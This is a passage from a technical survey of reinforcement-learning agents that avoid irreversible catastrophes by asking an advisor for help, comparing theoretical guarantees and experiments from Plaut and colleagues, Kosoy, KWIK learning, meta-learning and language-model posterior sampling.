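On the original two-button machine, this agent never presses the unsafe button, because it has never seen the advisor press it. Whenever the default learner proposes that button, the agent asks. But it asks far more often than Kosoy's agent, which delegates once. Over a million steps with the settings that Plaut and colleagues use, it asks about 30 times because a proposal is unfamiliar and about 32,000 times at random, if the default learner starts with equal weight on "press *a*" and "press *b*".

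### The assumption about similar states

The rule is safe only if the advisor's answer in one state is still useful in nearby states. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. Let π(s) be the advisor's action in state s, and let μ(s, x) be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when the agent takes action x in s. For some number L and any two states s and s′, they assume that

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

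If the agent in s copies what the advisor did in s′, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two states. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot. Plaut and colleagues reply that if the danger jumps at 3 mm, a good representation would place those two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or have the representation, as long as it can find the distance to the nearest stored state.

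This assumption is demanding when traps have sharp edges. Suppose a robot can safely drive forward one metre when a cliff edge is 1.001 metres away, but not when it is 0.999 metres away. Copying the answer from the first case to the second raises the risk from 0 to 1 over a difference of two millimetres, so L must be at least 500 per metre. The theorem still applies, but its regret bound is proportional to L.

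Plaut and colleagues report that without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even if the advisor's policy comes from a simple class. But local generalisation alone isn't enough. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) proved that in general any algorithm either keeps asking on a fixed share of steps or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this by also assuming that the advisor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. The 2025 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe, and the 2026 paper adds earning reward.

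### From harmless mistakes to permanent ones

The proof has three reductions, each turning a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. It starts with a learner that predicts the advisor's action at every step and always finds out whether it was right. The number of mistakes the learner makes depends on the size of the policy class, measured by its VC dimension *d*. The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the policies can produce every possible assignment of two actions. For example, the rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than *x* metres", one for each *x*, have *d* = 1.

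Someone who could pick every state might still force endless mistakes on this class, by always choosing a distance that the learner hasn't settled yet. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that no set of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed distribution. The learner then makes at most on the order of *d* · log T + 1/σ mistakes in T steps. (They also cover classes for which the number of mistakes is limited even if an opponent picks the states.)

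In the first reduction, the learner sees the advisor's action on only about *k* of the *T* steps. The agent picks these steps at random, so the mistakes on them are a fair sample of all the mistakes. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most *T*/*k* times the number a learner would make in *k* steps.

The second reduction adds the familiarity test. If the agent acts alone and the proposal is wrong, the advisor has still taken that action in a state at most *r* away, so the extra risk is at most L*r*. With M mistaken proposals, the total extra risk is at most L*r*M. The test also limits the number of queries. When the agent asks about a proposal that turns out to be right, the new state is more than *r* away from every stored state with the same answer. Only about (D/*r*)ⁿ such states fit into a region of diameter D. With A actions, the total number of queries is then at most on the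 order of

*k* + M + A · (D/*r*)ⁿ

The total extra risk has to shrink to zero as T grows, which is why the threshold *r* depends on the length of the run. A small average risk per step isn't enough, because an agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Even a single 1% risk at the first step reduces expected later reward by about 1%, a loss that grows in proportion to T.

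The third reduction converts safety into reward without changing the algorithm. The agent never uses rewards, so it behaves the same whatever μ we choose, and the limit on extra risk holds for every μ that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues let μ be the probability that the next state falls in some chosen set. If that set contains the states in which the machine is running, the limit implies that, at any given time, the agent's machine is at most slightly less likely to be running than the advisor's would be. The same holds for every other set of states, provided the transition probabilities satisfy local generalisation too.

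If the total extra risk is at most ρ, the agent loses at most ρ per step from being in worse states than the advisor, or ρT over all T steps. It loses at most one more unit per mistaken proposal from taking worse actions in those states.

### What the exponent means in practice

Plaut and colleagues set *r* = T^(−1/(n+1)) and *k* = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The regret is then at most on the order of

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (*d* · log T + 1/σ)

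and the number of queries grows with the same power of T. If we ignore the constants and logarithms and assume that the states lie in a region about 1 across, we get these numbers:

| Dimensions | Threshold *r* | Queries in a million steps | Length of run at which the agent asks on one step in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 10,000 steps |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1 million steps |
| 5 | 0.1 | 320,000 | 10¹² steps |
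| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 10²² steps |

In one dimension, the default learner makes about 32 mistaken proposals, each adding at most 0.001 to the risk. The total extra risk is at most about 0.032, so the agent loses at most about 32,000 of the million available units of reward. Keeping the logarithm would multiply this bound by about 14 even for the simplest policy class, and in ten dimensions the bound would then exceed the total available reward.

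A robot arm with five joints already needs ten dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint. With 1,000 dimensions, far fewer than a small camera image has, the formula gives queries on over 99% of a million steps. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as only barely sublinear when *n* is large, because the agent has to cover the whole space with queries. They suggest that starting with recorded data could help considerably.

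### What changes compared with Kosoy's guarantee

Plaut and colleagues list several differences between their result and Kosoy's theorem. Their state space can be infinite, their agent needs no posterior, and they use a fixed number of steps, where Kosoy lets γ approach 1. Kosoy's state space is finite, so her theorem doesn't need distances and avoids the exponential dependence on dimension. Plaut and colleagues also say that her regret bound grows linearly with the number of states. The bound in her main theorem has no such factor, though a world with more states will usually need more hypotheses.

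The most important difference for a user is that Plaut and colleagues prove their agent does nearly as well as the advisor, whereas Kosoy's agent can do better. Suppose ten buttons are all safe, but only one gives any reward, and the advisor presses a button at random on every step. The advisor gets a tenth of the available reward, and Kosoy's agent eventually gets nearly all of it. The theorem of Plaut and colleagues doesn't cover this advisor, because it assumes that the advisor always takes the same action in the same state. If the advisor always pressed the same useless button, their theorem would apply, but an agent that got no reward would satisfy it. Kosoy's theorem would not apply, because it assumes a sane advisor, which must sometimes take the best action.

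The newer theorem doesn't require the advisor to be safe. If the advisor sometimes enters traps, the guarantee still holds, but the agent will enter them about as often.

At long enough horizons, Kosoy's agent needs fewer queries than the newer method. With her settings, the number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the horizon, so a million steps would require about 32 times a constant. In one dimension, the newer method needs about 32,000 times a constant for the same number of steps. Regret grows as the 3/4 power of the horizon in both theorems. But Kosoy's constant contains a high power of the number of hypotheses, so her bound may guarantee nothing at realistic horizons. The newer method also doesn't need a horizon fixed in advance, because the agent can restart its settings each time the run doubles in length.

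### What "no posterior" saves

The paper's default learner still keeps a long list of weighted policies, a finite set that represents the full policy class. A weighted vote among them sets the probability that the agent proposes each action. After each random query, the agent divides a policy's weight by *e* if that policy predicted the wrong answer, then rescales all the weights.

This is the same calculation as Bayes's rule for an imagined advisor who departs from the policy 27% of the time. The agent therefore maintains something like a posterior, but over advisor policies instead of worlds. It needs no model of how the world responds to actions and no optimal plan for each hypothesis. The weights never reach zero, so the agent can't permanently rule out the right policy.

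The list can still be enormous, because the paper's upper bound on its length is (41T)^d policies. For a million steps, that is 41 million policies when *d* = 1, about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ when *d* = 2, and about 10⁷⁶ when *d* = 10. The amount of computation no longer depends on how complicated the world is, but it grows very quickly with the complexity of the advisor's policy.

A designer could use a default learner that needs less computation, because the second reduction works with any learner whose number of mistakes has a proved limit. If a neural network made ten times as many mistakes as the ideal learner, the limit on extra risk in one dimension would rise from 0.032 to 0.32. Protection weakens more gradually here than in Kosoy's algorithm, where the agent can lose all protection once the true hypothesis is dropped from the list. But the designer would have to prove the limit for the network,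 and good performance on past data would not be enough to prove it.

The familiarity test is fast because the memory holds only on the order of 1,000 states in one dimension and 285,000 in ten. But the guarantee depends on the agent measuring distances accurately. If its distances were 100 times too small, the limit on extra risk would rise from 0.032 to 3.2, which guarantees nothing. Plaut and colleagues compare assuming accurate distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and knows the policy class, and they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

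### Learners that never guess

Local generalisation lets an agent make some mistakes near traps because each one adds little risk. If no useful distance between states exists, the agent may have to avoid mistakes altogether. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a learner that does this. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate prediction or answer "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only after saying "I don't know". One inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen level. The number of "I don't know" answers must have a fixed limit, even if an opponent picks the inputs.

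If there are N hypotheses and no noise, the learner can predict whenever all the surviving hypotheses agree. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", and the correct answer eliminates at least one of them, so this happens at most N − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with one customer who starts fights and another who prevents them. With 20 customers, there are 380 hypotheses about who these two are. The learner therefore outputs "I don't know" at most 379 times, although about a million groups of customers could be in the bar.

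This learner becomes a delegating agent if the hypotheses are policies that the advisor might be following. The agent acts alone when all the surviving policies choose the same action, and otherwise asks. If the advisor is deterministic and the right policy is on the list, the agent always does what the advisor would do, so it enters a trap only if the advisor would. With a million policies, it asks at most 999,999 times, however long it runs. The corresponding limit for Kosoy's agent with a million hypotheses was about 38 billion expected delegations. However, this agent can't do better than its advisor, and it still has to go through the list at every step.

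Li and colleagues wrote their definition with exploration in mind. In the methods that inspired them, the agent treats unknown actions as promising and tries them, which is fatal if one leads to a trap. The definition guarantees only that the learner recognises what it doesn't know, so whether the agent avoids permanent mistakes depends on whether it then experiments or asks the advisor.

The limit on queries can also be very large. To learn a weighted sum of ten known features without noise, the learner needs to say "I don't know" only ten times. When answers are noisy and the permitted error is 0.1, Li and colleagues report a bound of about 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even without noise, a learner that never guesses may have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times to learn a rule of the form "press *a* only if lights 3, 7 and 12 are all on" when there are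 40 lights. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes on the same problem.

Allowing even a few mistakes reduces the number of queries dramatically. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, prove that a learner with N hypotheses that may make up to *j* mistakes needs at most

(*j* + 1) · N^(1/(*j*+1))

The learner of Sayedi and colleagues follows the majority when only a small minority of hypotheses disagrees. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and asks. With a million hypotheses, it says "I don't know" at most 2,000 times if it is allowed one mistake, 300 times if allowed two and 60 times if allowed five. The general method still has to go through all the hypotheses, but Sayedi and colleagues give fast algorithms for two classes.

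Near a trap, even one permitted mistake may be fatal. When it would be, the agent has to make all N − 1 queries in the worst case. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, use learners of this mixed type in an agent that combines a teacher's demonstrations with its own exploration. Such an agent would need some way to ensure that none of its permitted mistakes is an irreversible action.

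### When the advisor's answers are noisy

A human advisor may give different answers in the same situation. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) models the answers as random, with probabilities that depend on the state. The agent aims to match the advisor's most likely action. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely actions. For example, an advisor who chooses between two buttons and picks the right one 60% of the time has a margin of 0.2.

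The agent trains a regression model to predict the advisor's answers. At each step, it searches the model class for models that stay close to its past predictions on the steps where it asked, and finds the one whose prediction for the current step differs most from the agent's. If the difference is large enough to change the preferred action, the agent asks the advisor.

If the margin is always larger than some number *g*, the regret and the number of queries are at most on the order of

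regret: ℓ/*g*

queries: ℓ · E/*g*²

Here ℓ is the regression learner's regret, which is about ln N for N models and *d* · ln T for a linear model with *d* features. E is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest series of states in which each state could still surprise an agent that knew the right answers in all the earlier ones. It plays a role similar to that of Kosoy's prediction dimension.

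With ten features, a margin of 0.2 and a million steps, these formulas give a regret of about 700 and about 35,000 queries, ignoring constants. The number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, except that each step on which the advisor's margin is below *g* can add another query. For a list of a million unrelated models, E can be nearly a million, and the bound then exceeds the number of steps.

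Sekhari and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. They construct a class of √T models for which any algorithm that makes fewer than √T queries over T steps has a regret of at least √T in some case. For a million steps, that means 1,000 models and 1,000 queries.

These results don't protect the agent from permanent mistakes. In the basic setting, the agent's actions don't affect later states. The version for decision processes divides the run into episodes of H steps that each start afresh, so a trap can ruin only the rest of one episode. Both algorithms act before querying the advisor, so the answer comes too late to prevent a mistake on that step.

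The proof for the basic setting shows that, with high probability, every action the agent takes without asking matches the advisor's preferred action. When the agent does ask, it could ask before acting and then take the action in the answer. It would then avoid traps with the same high probability, provided the advisor's preferred actions were safe and the noise never produced a fatal answer. Sekhari and colleagues don't analyse this variant, and the condition on the noise is strict. A softmax model, for example, gives even fatal answers some positive probability.

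In the episodic version, the advisor needs a clear margin only in states that the ideal policy would visit. This is more realistic than requiring a clear margin everywhere, since a good driver may not know what to do in an emergency that only a bad driver would cause. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that recordings of an advisor can be a poor substitute for asking it questions. In their example, a learner that has only recordings of a noisy advisor needs on the order of 2^H of them, where H is the number of steps in each task. For 30 steps, that is about a billion recordings.

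The agent needs no posterior, but at every step it has to search for the model that disagrees most. This search is manageable for linear models. With a neural network, the search may miss that model, and the agent would then underestimate its uncertainty and act alone when it should have asked.

### Trial runs in place of advice

An agent can also ask what would happen rather than what to do. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019), the agent specifies a policy and requests a rollout, a trial run that shows the resulting transitions. On the two-button machine, the agent could request a rollout of "press *b*" and see whether the machine breaks. To avoid harm, the rollout must come from outside the agent's own world, for example from an accurate simulator.

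Over T steps, the algorithm achieves what Maillard and colleagues call active regret of order √T in a large class of MDPs with permanent mistakes, and it requests only on the order of log T transitions. For a million steps, that means regret of about 1,000 and about 14 requested transitions, up to constants. Plaut and colleagues point out that the result requires finitely many states and that the regret grows linearly with their number. The regret bound also depends on the particular MDP, so low regret in one world doesn't guarantee low regret in another. In experiments on small grid worlds, the algorithm outperformed two standard methods that explore without such help.

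### Exploring outwards from known-safe actions

Kosoy has proposed the expanding safety envelope, a way for an agent to explore near traps without an advisor. The designer starts with an explicit list of hypotheses and marks some actions in each state as safe under each hypothesis. As before, a safe action doesn't lower the best long-term value the agent can attain. The designer can leave some safe actions unmarked, but must mark at least one long-term optimal action in each state.

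At first the agent may take only actions that are safe under every hypothesis, and picks among them at random. If it reaches a state with no such action, the attempt fails. Otherwise it eventually settles into a set of states it keeps revisiting. It learns how the permitted actions work there and eliminates the hypotheses that predicted something else. If more actions are then safe under all the remaining hypotheses, the agent explores again with the larger set. It continues until it has enough safe actions for an optimal policy or learns nothing new.

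The original two-button machine fails this test because neither button is safe in both worlds. Suppose we add a harmless button *c* that turns on a red lamp in the *a*-world and a green lamp in the *b*-world. The agent can press only *c* at first, but it can then tell from the lamp's color which world it is in and press the right button.

Kosoy argues that a computer can work through all the stages in advance and decide whether the method will succeed, in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the computer has to track the sets of states in which the agent might settle. These sets can't overlap in the first stage, and she argues that the computer can treat them as separate in later stages too, so there are never more sets than states.

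This doesn't contradict the proof that checking learnability is NP-hard, because the envelope test answers a narrower question, and some learnable priors fail it. One example is the clause machine with the two clauses "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Making x₂ true satisfies both clauses, so an agent can succeed under both hypotheses. But every press at the first two stations is safe under both hypotheses, since x₃ can still satisfy either clause. An agent that picks among these presses at random may reach the third station, where only "true" is safe under one hypothesis and only "false" under the other, and the attempt fails.

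The marks play the same role as the advisor models do in the safety check of Kosoy's delegating algorithm. When no action passes the check, the delegating agent asks its advisor, which an agent with only an envelope cannot do.

Kosoy leaves open what regret bound such an agent would satisfy. She also asks how to find the most probable set of hypotheses that passes the test when the full list fails it. She speculates that finding the best set may be infeasible but that a computer could find one nearly as good. She suspects a link to the unique games conjecture, an unproved claim about which optimisation problems computers can approximate. An agent that relied on such a set could still enter a trap if the truth lay outside it, and Kosoy would want it to keep avoiding other traps afterwards.

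She doesn't expect the method to make an agent Bayes-optimal, but she hopes it will be a good enough approximation if the agent is optimistic about doubts that are easy to resolve and pessimistic about those that are hard to resolve. She suggests applying the same idea to reversible but very harmful mistakes, because most known regret bounds depend on the worst mistake the world allows.

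## Experiments with approximate planners and meta-learned agents

A Bayes-optimal agent needs no separate rule for when to ask, because its plan already includes every query whose expected benefit outweighs the loss from asking. Computing that plan exactly is intractable when there are traps, so several groups have built approximations and tested how well they explore in ordinary exploration problems. Their behavior near a trap or with an advisor mostly has to be inferred from their mechanisms.

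### A bonus for untried actions

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, avoid planning over beliefs altogether. At each step their agent takes the average transition rule under its current belief, treats it as the truth, and solves that single MDP. To make up for ignoring future learning, it adds a bonus to the reward of each action *x* in each state *s*:

β / (1 + n(s, x))

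Here n counts how often the agent has tried the action in that state, including any imaginary tries that the prior represents. If the agent looks H steps ahead and β = 2H², the bonus is at least as large as anything the agent could gain by learning. Kolter and Ng prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the agent then falls more than ε short of the Bayes-optimal policy on at most the order of

(S · A · H⁶ / ε²) · ln(S · A / δ)

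steps, for S states and A actions.

The experiment used a chain of five states with two actions, each of which has the opposite effect one time in five. With H = 6, δ = 0.05 and an error of a tenth of the maximum reward, the bound allows about 7 million poor steps, ignoring the constant, while the test runs lasted only 5,000 steps. The theorem requires β = 72, but the agent did best with β = 2.5, which the theorem doesn't cover. At that setting it earned more than an agent that explores more because its bonus shrinks only as 1/√n.

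The theorem's bonus is dangerous near a trap. Take the machine on which *a* gives 0.9 per step, while *b* is an upgrade with probability 1% and otherwise breaks the machine. Suppose the agent looks 10 steps ahead and its prior counts as one try of each button in each state. Then β is 200 and every button starts with a bonus of 100, although the real reward over 10 steps is at most 10. The agent presses *a* first because its reward is higher. This cuts the bonus on *a* to about 67, so the agent presses *b* on the second step. The likely breakdown doesn't deter it, because the buttons of a broken machine, which it has never tried, still carry the full bonus.

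An advisor alone would not fix this. Kolter and Ng's belief treats each action in each state as a separate unknown, so the agent would learn nothing about *b* from seeing the advisor press *a*.

### Searching over future beliefs

Guez, Silver and Dayan do plan over beliefs in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, but they examine only a sample of the possible futures. Before each real step, their algorithm, BAMCP, runs many simulations:

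1. Draw one world from the current posterior.
2. Starting from the present, choose actions that did well in earlier simulations or that the search has seldom tried.
3. On reaching a history that no earlier simulation has reached, finish with a quick, partly random policy, called a rollout.
4. Add the resulting reward to a running average for every action along the way.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

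The search doesn't need to apply Bayes's rule inside a simulation, and never does, as the two-button machine illustrates. Pressing *a* in the *b*-world breaks the machine, so the simulations in which it still runs after *a* are exactly those that drew the *a*-world. Their averages therefore match what an agent with an updated posterior would compute. The algorithm also draws only the parts of a world that a simulation visits, which made it 35 times faster on a maze. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) points out that the posterior in such work usually covers the transition rule but not the rewards. Kosoy's agent is also uncertain about the transition rule and not the rewards.

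As the number of simulations grows without limit, the agent's values converge on the Bayes-optimal ones, up to a chosen numerical precision. No theorem bounds the loss for a fixed number of simulations, so the evidence for realistic budgets comes from experiments. Guez and colleagues allowed at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step and recorded these average total rewards:

| Task | States | Steps | Tree search | Kolter and Ng's bonus |
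|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop | 9 | 1,000 | 388 | 386 |
| Small grid | 25 | 1,000 | 73 | 68 |
| Large grid | 100 | 2,000 | 33 | 10 |
| Maze with three flags | 264 | 20,000 | 965 | 185 |

The bonus method earned about as much as tree search on the smallest task but less than a fifth as much on the maze, even though Guez and colleagues tuned its β for each task and used the same search constant for their own method throughout. Tree search also worked on an infinite grid, but the agent earned less when its prior swapped the row and column parameters.

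Guez and colleagues acknowledge that the search can go wrong for a long time if the best plan begins with a stretch of low reward. A query that lowers reward now and raises it later is such a plan. In their rollouts the agent acts at random half of the time, so on the two-button machine it presses the unsafe button on at least a quarter of the steps. With their discount factor of 0.95, such a rollout values a running machine at no more than about 3.5 steps of reward, although its true value is 20. Suppose the agent loses 5 steps of reward by asking the advisor. The answer is worth about 9.5 steps, so the agent should ask, but a search that has only just begun would press a button at random. More simulations correct this error, but they are less reliable against a rare danger, because even 1,000 draws from the posterior can easily miss it.

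### Training a network on many worlds

Tree search repeats its work at every step. Meta-learning does the work in advance, by training one network on a great many tasks. The network is usually recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory from each step to the next. The trainer draws a task, lets the network act in it without saying which task it is, adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward, and moves on to another task. Over many repetitions this maximises

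J(w) = Σ p(θ) · V(w, θ)

where p(θ) is the probability of drawing task θ and V(w, θ) is the expected total reward in that task of a network with weights *w*.

This is the definition of Bayes-optimality with p as the prior. The network's action can depend on everything it has seen, so if training finds the best possible network, it will be Bayes-optimal for the training tasks, even though nobody programmed Bayes's rule into it. Researchers call this amortised inference, because most of the computation happens once, during training, and each later decision takes a single pass through the network.

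In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared meta-trained networks with exact Bayesian agents on 14 tasks for which they could compute the exact answer. Ten were prediction tasks, such as guessing the next toss of a biased coin, and four were two-armed bandits, all lasting 20 steps. The networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that of the exact Bayesian agents, and different training runs converged on the same behaviour.

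Mikulik and colleagues also compared the recurrent network's memory with the exact agent's state, for example its counts of heads and tails. They trained one network to translate the exact agent's state into the recurrent network's memory, and another to translate in the opposite direction. The translated state could replace the recurrent network's memory very well, but replacing the exact agent's state with the translated memory was less accurate. One likely reason is that the recurrent network stores heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, although both lead to the same belief.

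These are tiny problems, and Mikulik and colleagues warn that in harder ones the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not find it. For bandits, they measure the difference in average reward, which a rare fatal error would hardly change. If a network makes a mistake that loses everything in one task out of 10,000, its average reward falls by 0.01%.

Zintgraf and colleagues give their agent, variBAD, an explicit belief about the task. An encoder turns the history so far into a mean and a spread for each of a few numbers that describe the task. During training, a decoder has to predict all the states and rewards of the run from this description, including those still to come. The policy receives the current state, the means and the spreads, so it can act differently when the agent is unsure.

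On Zintgraf and colleagues' grid with a hidden goal, VariBAD's description of the task had five numbers, and its spread dropped almost to zero when the agent found the goal. From the third episode on, VariBAD performed as well as an agent that knew the goal. The Bayes-optimal agent reached that level one episode earlier, and posterior sampling three episodes later. They also trained simulated robots to run in an unknown direction, at an unknown speed or with an unknown body. VariBAD adapted within the first episode, while a method close to posterior sampling did well only from the third.

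Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for the robots, so those results show that variBAD outperforms the methods it was compared with, but not how close it is to optimal. Zintgraf and colleagues say that it has no formal guarantee, and that on tasks outside the training distribution its inference will be wrong and its policy won't have learned how to use the result. They suggest checking the decoder's predictions for signs of an unfamiliar task. An agent could ask for help when those predictions fail, but it would discover the failure only after acting, which is too late if the action led into a trap.

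### Transformers as posterior samplers

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent from examples instead of rewards. For each sampled task, they collect a record of actions and results, then train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the best action from that record alone. They call this a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT). In a new task, its weights stay fixed, and it learns only from the growing record in its input.

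If the same record could have come from several tasks, the most accurate prediction gives each action its posterior probability of being the best. An agent that draws its action from this prediction is doing Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove that a DPT behaves exactly like posterior sampling if it fits the training distribution perfectly and its input also includes the states and actions of the current episode. Without them, the network's actions could follow a different hypothesis at every step.

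The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) matched standard algorithms over 500 steps on five-armed bandits. In a dark room of 100 cells, it learned to find goals that never appeared in training. When given records of random movement that earned an average reward of 1.1, it earned 61.5.

The regret bound over K episodes of H steps is of order

C · H^(3/2) · S · √(A · K)

up to logarithmic factors, where C is the largest factor by which any task is more common in use than in training. If a hazard occurs in 1% of real tasks but only 0.01% of training tasks, C is at least 100. If it never occurs in training, the theorem gives no bound.

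Even perfect training would not make this agent safe, because posterior sampling eventually presses *b* on the machine with the possible upgrade. Always taking the most probable action, as Lee and colleagues do when the record is fixed, would prevent this, but the agent would still have to guess on the original two-button machine. Adding an "ask" action wouldn't help, because the training examples come from a policy with full information about the task. If asking carries any penalty, that policy never asks, so DPT would learn never to ask either.

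Researchers still rely on the theoretical link to posterior sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) attributes the success of such training to the transformer implicitly forming a posterior, drawing a task from it and following that task's best policy. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained transformers do this, using two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet on the bandit problems they studied.

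The first condition is that an agent's choices depend only on the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm. Chen and colleagues sorted each record by reward, or replaced an arm's rewards with others that had the same total, and checked whether the action probabilities changed. The second condition is that an agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move. If it expects future evidence to make it more confident in an arm, it should already be more confident. Testing this requires a model that also predicts rewards, so they built two variants of DPT that do.

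All three models failed every test of the first condition, and the two variants failed nearly every test of the second. A redesigned network that ignores the order of the record still failed when individual rewards changed but their totals stayed the same. With 5,000 samples per test, even small deviations are detectable, so a model can fail these tests and still act well. One variant's regret stayed close to that of Thompson sampling. But an agent that uses its posterior to decide when to ask needs accurate probabilities, and low regret on a bandit is poor evidence that it has them.

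### Posterior sampling in words

*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) carries out the steps of posterior sampling explicitly, using a language model in three roles, rather than relying on a network to learn the procedure. The posterior is a text that describes what the agent knows and how sure it is. One copy of the model generates a plausible hypothesis from this text. Another chooses actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true. After each episode, a third revises the text based on what happened.

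The method suits tasks that are easy to describe in words. The agent was better than three other language-model designs at finding a three-digit code within eight attempts and at playing Wordle. On a five-armed bandit, it did better than ordinary Thompson sampling over 100 steps, but only after Arumugam and Griffiths raised the randomness setting of the model that writes the hypotheses. At lower settings, the model mostly proposed the arm that had produced a reward most often so far, which can lead the agent to neglect a better one.

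The design struggled more in RiverSwim, a random environment where the agent has to swim against a current through a row of states to reach a large reward. With three states, GPT-4o failed to learn reliably, while o1-mini kept pace with exact posterior sampling. With four states, o1-mini's regret also became linear. The text describing the agent's beliefs kept assigning probability to transitions that never happen, and the acting model often chose badly even when the hypothesis was accurate. GPT-4o's updates had also occasionally dropped a transition from the text altogether. Both models date from 2024 and later ones are far more capable, so four states is unlikely to be the limit now. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) recommends the design as a template, citing the results on tasks such as Wordle.

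Two other experiments are more directly relevant to delegation. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes of a complaint, and the true cause was sometimes missing. The agent did much better once Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the true cause. Near a trap, an omission like this would violate the first condition of Kosoy's proof.

The other experiment was a bandit with ten ordinary arms, one of which pays 1 while the rest pay nothing, and an eleventh arm whose small payment reveals which one is best. Posterior sampling never pulls the eleventh arm, because it isn't the best arm under any hypothesis. Asking an advisor has the same drawback if it costs anything, which is why Kosoy's agent needs a check in addition to its sampling. Arumugam and Griffiths also tried a rule that minimises

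(expected loss)² / (information gained)

and this agent pulled the revealing arm at once. On the two-button machine, pressing a button and asking are equally informative, but pressing risks half of all future reward, so the rule would favour asking. In their version, however, a language model estimates both quantities, and an underestimated danger would make pressing look cheap.

### Adding an advisor to the training

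No agent faced a permanent trap or could hand a decision to an advisor in the experiments by Kolter and Ng, Guez and colleagues, Mikulik and colleagues, Zintgraf and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, or Arumugam and Griffiths. Bandits have no states to get stuck in, and the mazes and rooms return the agent to the start. The customer-service task came closest to letting the agent query an advisor, since it could question the customer, but the customer didn't know the solution.

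Meta-learning could include both traps and an advisor. The trainer would draw simulated worlds with traps, add to each a simulated advisor who knows that world, and give the network an extra action that lets the advisor choose. Each query would subtract a little reward. On the two-button machine with γ = 0.99, a running machine is worth 100 steps of reward. If a query subtracts 1, guessing earns about 50 on average and asking once earns about 99, so training would push the network to ask.

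A network trained in this way would weigh each risk against the penalty for a query, whereas Kosoy's agent asks whenever the action is forbidden under any surviving hypothesis. With these numbers, the network would ask only if the danger exceeded about 1%. An agent that faced 50 separate dangers of 0.9% each would accept all of them and have a 36% chance of at least one disaster. A lower penalty would make it more careful. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) instead changes meta-training to make agents sensitive to risk and to situations in which they lack knowledge, and reports both effects in experiments on basic decision problems.

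The network's caution would depend on the simulated worlds, which take the place of Kosoy's list of hypotheses. If a red lamp marked every trap in training, the network could learn to ask only when it sees red, and walk into an unmarked trap without asking. It would also learn to trust an advisor who behaves like the simulated one. Rare traps would be hard to learn even with an accurate simulator. A trap that appears in one world out of 10,000 comes up about 100 times in a million training runs, and avoiding it raises the average reward by at most 0.01%, which the noise of training can easily hide.

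The network would also learn about traps by falling into them. Early in training it acts almost at random and breaks thousands of simulated machines, which is harmless only because the simulator can be restarted. Someone must therefore already know what the dangers look like and be able to simulate them accurately. Training gives the network no reason to consult the advisor about dangers that nobody thought to simulate.

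## Experiments with ensembles and bootstrapped value functions that decide when to ask

A designer who can't simulate every danger in advance can train several networks on the agent's own experience and have the agent ask the advisor whenever the networks' predictions differ widely. Their disagreement serves as an estimate of posterior uncertainty. Researchers have tested this on video games, simulated cars and real robot arms. In all the main experiments, the agent restarted after a failure, and few researchers counted the mistakes it made while learning.

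### Several estimates of future reward

Many agents learn a value function Q(s, x), which estimates the total discounted reward from taking action *x* in state *s* and acting well afterwards. A single network gives one number per action and doesn't indicate how reliable that number is. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) trains several estimates at once, an idea taken from the bootstrap, a statistical method that recomputes an estimate on many resamples of a data set to see how much it varies. The network has a shared body and K separate output layers, called heads. A random draw for each head decides whether it trains on a given piece of experience.

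When the agent takes action *x* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and reaches state *s′*, head *k* adjusts its weights to reduce

( r + γ · maxᵧ Qₖ(s′, y) − Qₖ(s, x) )²

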